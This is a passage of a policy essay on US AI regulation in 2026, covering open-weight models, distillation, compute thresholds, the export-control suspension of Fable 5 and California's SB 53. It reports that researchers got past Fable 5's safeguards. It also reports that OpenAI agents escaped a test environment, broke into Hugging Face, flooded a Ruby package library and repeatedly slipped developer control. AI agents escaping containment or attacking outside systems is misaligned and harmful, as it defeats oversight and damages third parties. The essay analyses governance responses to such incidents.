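On the day of kache's reply, 25 companies including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, prompted the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The companies acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because nobody can recall them, but asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions". They also defended distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, as a normal technique, and wanted narrow legal remedies for its abuse.

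OpenAI and Google signed the letter over the weekend, and by August it had more than 200 names. Anthropic was the only major American lab not to sign. OpenAI's signature was somewhat surprising because, two days before the letter came out, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described both companies warning officials about powerful open-weight models. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said that scrutiny of these models could amount to regulatory capture.

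Amodei replied in a statement that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because the people likely to misuse them aren't legitimate American businesses. He acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal." He wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against "industrial-scale" distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He declined to endorse the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared the opposite was true in biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly while a defence could take years.

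Mandatory testing is the weaker argument for regulatory capture. Anthropic's models would have to pass the tests too, and Amodei spoke favorably of proposals that exempt start-ups' and universities' less capable models. Open-weight developers might fail more often because they can't monitor use or withdraw a model after release, and closed labs would benefit. But that advantage would come from a real difference between the products, and the tests could also show that the difference doesn't matter much.

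Distillation is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic sells access to the models that its competitors distil, so a crackdown directly protects its business. Advocates of open models told Axios that treating distillation as theft could also restrict models that their developers had built independently. A crackdown would burden ordinary customers too. To stop someone from harvesting answers through thousands of accounts, a provider has to work out who is behind them, and identity checks are an obvious way to do that. This seems the most likely way for know-your-customer rules to reach someone like kache, and the labs could impose them without any new law.

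None of that shows why Anthropic wants the crackdown. Amodei says he wants it because distillation lets China get round the limits on chips, and someone who believed that would ask for the same thing even with no business to protect. He also rejected a ban that would have shielded his company, which counts in his favour. His stated reason would be less believable if Anthropic began asking for limits on distillation by small American developers, who have no part in the danger he describes.

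## Can the rules be enforced?

People call AI rules unenforceable for several reasons. One is that a compute threshold measures the wrong thing, so regulators watch the wrong models. Others are that nobody can recall a model's weights after release and that California has little hold over a company in Beijing. Each of these complaints can be true without the others. A badly chosen threshold is still easy to enforce against a company in San Francisco, and a ban on a model that people have already downloaded is hard to enforce even if everyone agrees that the model is dangerous.

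### What a compute threshold measures

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, objected to measuring models by size in November 2023, shortly after Biden's executive order. In a post that Willison quoted on his blog, he called limits on size or compute "akin to putting size caps on databases or transistor count caps on electronics" and predicted that they wouldn't age well. But he acknowledged that reckless uses of AI and monopolistic behavior by some model providers might need regulation.

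This works better as a forecast than as a description. Neither Biden's order nor SB 1047 capped compute. Training compute is also more informative about a model than size is about a database, since models built in the same way generally get more capable with more compute. But the 10^26 threshold became outdated fairly quickly.

Part of the reason is better algorithms. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-modelling performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 1.6 × 10^24 in four years. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, is an example. It uses 32 billion parameters per token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 3% of the threshold and perhaps a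 seventh of what the original GPT-4 took in 2023, though Kimi K2 is clearly the better model.

Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and capability. In its January 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek tested a model with 32 billion parameters on the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. The model scored 47% after reinforcement learning, and 73% when it was instead fine-tuned on worked solutions from R1. A threshold based on the compute used to train the smaller model doesn't count the compute used to train R1.

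Developers can also improve a model's results without more training compute by using more computation when the model runs. DeepSeek reported that an early version of R1 scored 71% on the same contest when it answered each question once, and 87% when it answered each question 64 times and its most common answer was counted.

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept all this. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two governance researchers, argued in 2024 that training compute should be an initial filter for choosing which models to examine, and that the examination should determine whether they are dangerous. The largest labs use the better algorithms too, so the most capable model at any time will probably still be among those that took the most compute to train. The filter works less well for models that reach the same ability a year or two later with much less compute, because they fall below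 the threshold.

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass.

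Advocates of revising the threshold don't always mention that a lower one could cover small developers. At the price used earlier ($2 an hour for an H100), 3 × 10^24 FLOP costs about $4 million, so a threshold low enough to cover Kimi K2 would also cover any start-up that spends $4 million on one training run. The complaint about small builders, which was weak against SB 1047, would then be a good one. Selecting developers by revenue or total spending, as SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act partly do, avoids most of this problem.

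### The suspension of Fable 5

The US government did not need a compute threshold to act against Anthropic in June 2026. The company had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations doing defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter invoking export controls. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

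The letter required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. It gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all customers' access to both models the same day. Its other models remained available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that it knew of no earlier case in which the US had used export controls against a particular frontier model.

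The order was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify some software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then ran the same tests on weaker models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists three that found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, a later Chinese model in the Kimi line. In the one case where Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, every model tested could do the same, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it badly wanted its product back. But if the results are even roughly right, the order withdrew an ability that anyone could get elsewhere.

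The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work with its testers, and computing power for its research. No statute required the government's approval, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

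*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, took the reversal as a sign that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable models remained available. That may explain why the government relented, but it seems wrong as a claim about enforcement, because Anthropic complied within hours and stayed compliant for eighteen days, and the government won concessions. The order was imprecise, however. Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, noted in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that US citizens were in theory still allowed to use the model, but in practice Froman had no access either.

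The enforcement argument is false for closed models, and anyone who shares kache's fear of a kill switch can cite a real example. That example is limited, since the order turned off two models for everyone, and a developer who used several suppliers could switch to another that evening.

Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, charged in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (2026) that investors who had backed Trump partly because of Biden's "very mild executive order" were now defending a far harsher measure or keeping quiet about it. He is right that Trump's measure was far harsher, since it took a product off the market, while Biden's order required reports. The charge against the investors is harder to judge, because some who kept quiet may have objected to the measure but not wanted to criticize an administration that had just shown it could do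 this with a letter.

### Downloads, hosts and Chinese models

Open weights are harder to control than models run on a company's own servers. Sherman (2026) pointed out during the suspension, in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, that export controls have historically worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods. Anthropic could comply with the order because Fable 5 ran on servers it controlled. If it had published the weights on the Tuesday, a letter on the Friday could not have got them back.

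Customers noticed the suspension, and by 9 July they were moving towards open models, according to the news agency AFP's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* (2026). But the suspension can't be the whole explanation. While it was still in force, Lambert and Xu wrote in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (2026) that American start-ups in coding, law and other fields were already using open models every day, including Chinese ones, which they attributed to price. They feared that Washington would restrict open models next and that other countries would then adopt China's. Kimi K3 came out a few weeks later and was close enough to the best American models to prompt the open-weights letter.

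Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about how people use AI, has replied that a government could ban a model like that without having to stop anyone from downloading the weights. It could bar companies from hosting or using models it hasn't approved.

The cost of running large models supports Mollick on this point. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, which take up a terabyte at one byte each. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 13 of them, and 16 in practice because they usually come in servers of eight. Renting 16 costs about $23,000 a month, more than twice Dingboard's revenue in its best month. A small business therefore uses such a model through a hosting company that spreads the cost over many customers. The hosting company is easier to regulate because it has an address, a bank account and lawyers. A model with 30 billion parameters fits on a single chip,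 and inspectors are unlikely to find out who is running one.

Congress took the same approach to TikTok in 2024, with a law that penalized app stores and hosting companies rather than the app's users. The companies obeyed it as long as they believed the government would enforce it. TikTok went offline in the United States for less than a day in January 2025. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law and repeatedly extended that order.

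A hosting ban would reach a Chinese developer in the same indirect way. California can't easily collect a fine from Moonshot AI, but American governments can decide whether American companies may sell access to its models. A ban would keep most legitimate businesses from using an unapproved model, but it would do very little to stop a criminal group with its own hardware or anyone in a country without the ban. Amodei had made much the same point about who misuses these models. Mollick's reply shows that a ban could be enforced against the people who worry the government least. If the purpose is to keep Chinese software out of American companies, a ban could work quite well, though small builders would bear much of the burden.

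### After the Hugging Face break-in

The rules ought to be easiest to enforce against developers, because they are few, large and mostly in California. In July 2026, an incident at one of them, OpenAI, was a hard test of the state's new law. During an internal evaluation of its models' hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing open models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, says about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents involved joined the attack. OpenAI, which announced the incident on 21 July, has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

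SB 53 had been in force for six months, and it probably didn't require OpenAI to report any of this to the state. The law has four categories of "critical safety incident". As LawAI explains, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. A catastrophic harm has to involve 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the developer makes that judgment itself. The incident must also involve a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and it isn't publicly known whether the unreleased model mainly responsible was above that threshold.

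Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener has called the law's failure to cover the break-in a mistake. SB 1047 would have come closer to covering it, because its definition of a safety incident included a covered model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. But it would have had the same difficulty with a model of unknown size.

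Even where SB 53 applies, the state learns little. Under the clause reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database, a developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The report need only include the date, a brief account of what happened and why it counts as a reportable incident, and whether the company was using the model internally. Under the law, the state's emergency office can't order a follow-up. The public gets one anonymized summary a year, starting in 2027, so outsiders can't yet tell how many reports developers have filed.

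OpenAI, a San Francisco company, did report the break-in to the European Union's AI Office, even though California's own law probably didn't require a report. This counts against the view that foreign developers are always out of reach. The AI Office has leverage over OpenAI because the company sells in Europe and has signed the EU's code of practice. But the duty to report is uncertain even in the EU. LawAI notes that the EU's definition of a serious incident seems to cover only physical damage to property, and that the broader reading, which includes cyberattacks, comes from guidance that doesn't bind the courts. OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded a public library of Ruby code with hundreds of packages.

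In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Newsom has ordered state agencies to recommend a new definition of reportable incidents. LawAI wants the definition to list observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, whether or not anyone is harmed. It also wants the reporting duty to cover all of a frontier developer's models, because it expects models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP to overtake today's best soon. That would fix the compute threshold problem for reporting without extending the duty to any more small companies.

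SB 53 also penalizes large developers that don't follow their own published safety frameworks. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released new models without the risk assessments it had promised to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). No penalty had followed by early December.

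The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, instead sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are decades older than any AI statute. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major lab has identified, and that the company has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

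The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI admitted to his office during its investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Attorney General Bonta also complains that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and he is still trying to get better records. OpenAI may dispute that description, and no court has ruled on any of it. Mowshowitz had expected lawsuits like this with or without SB 1047, and thought the bill would mainly have given the courts better records.
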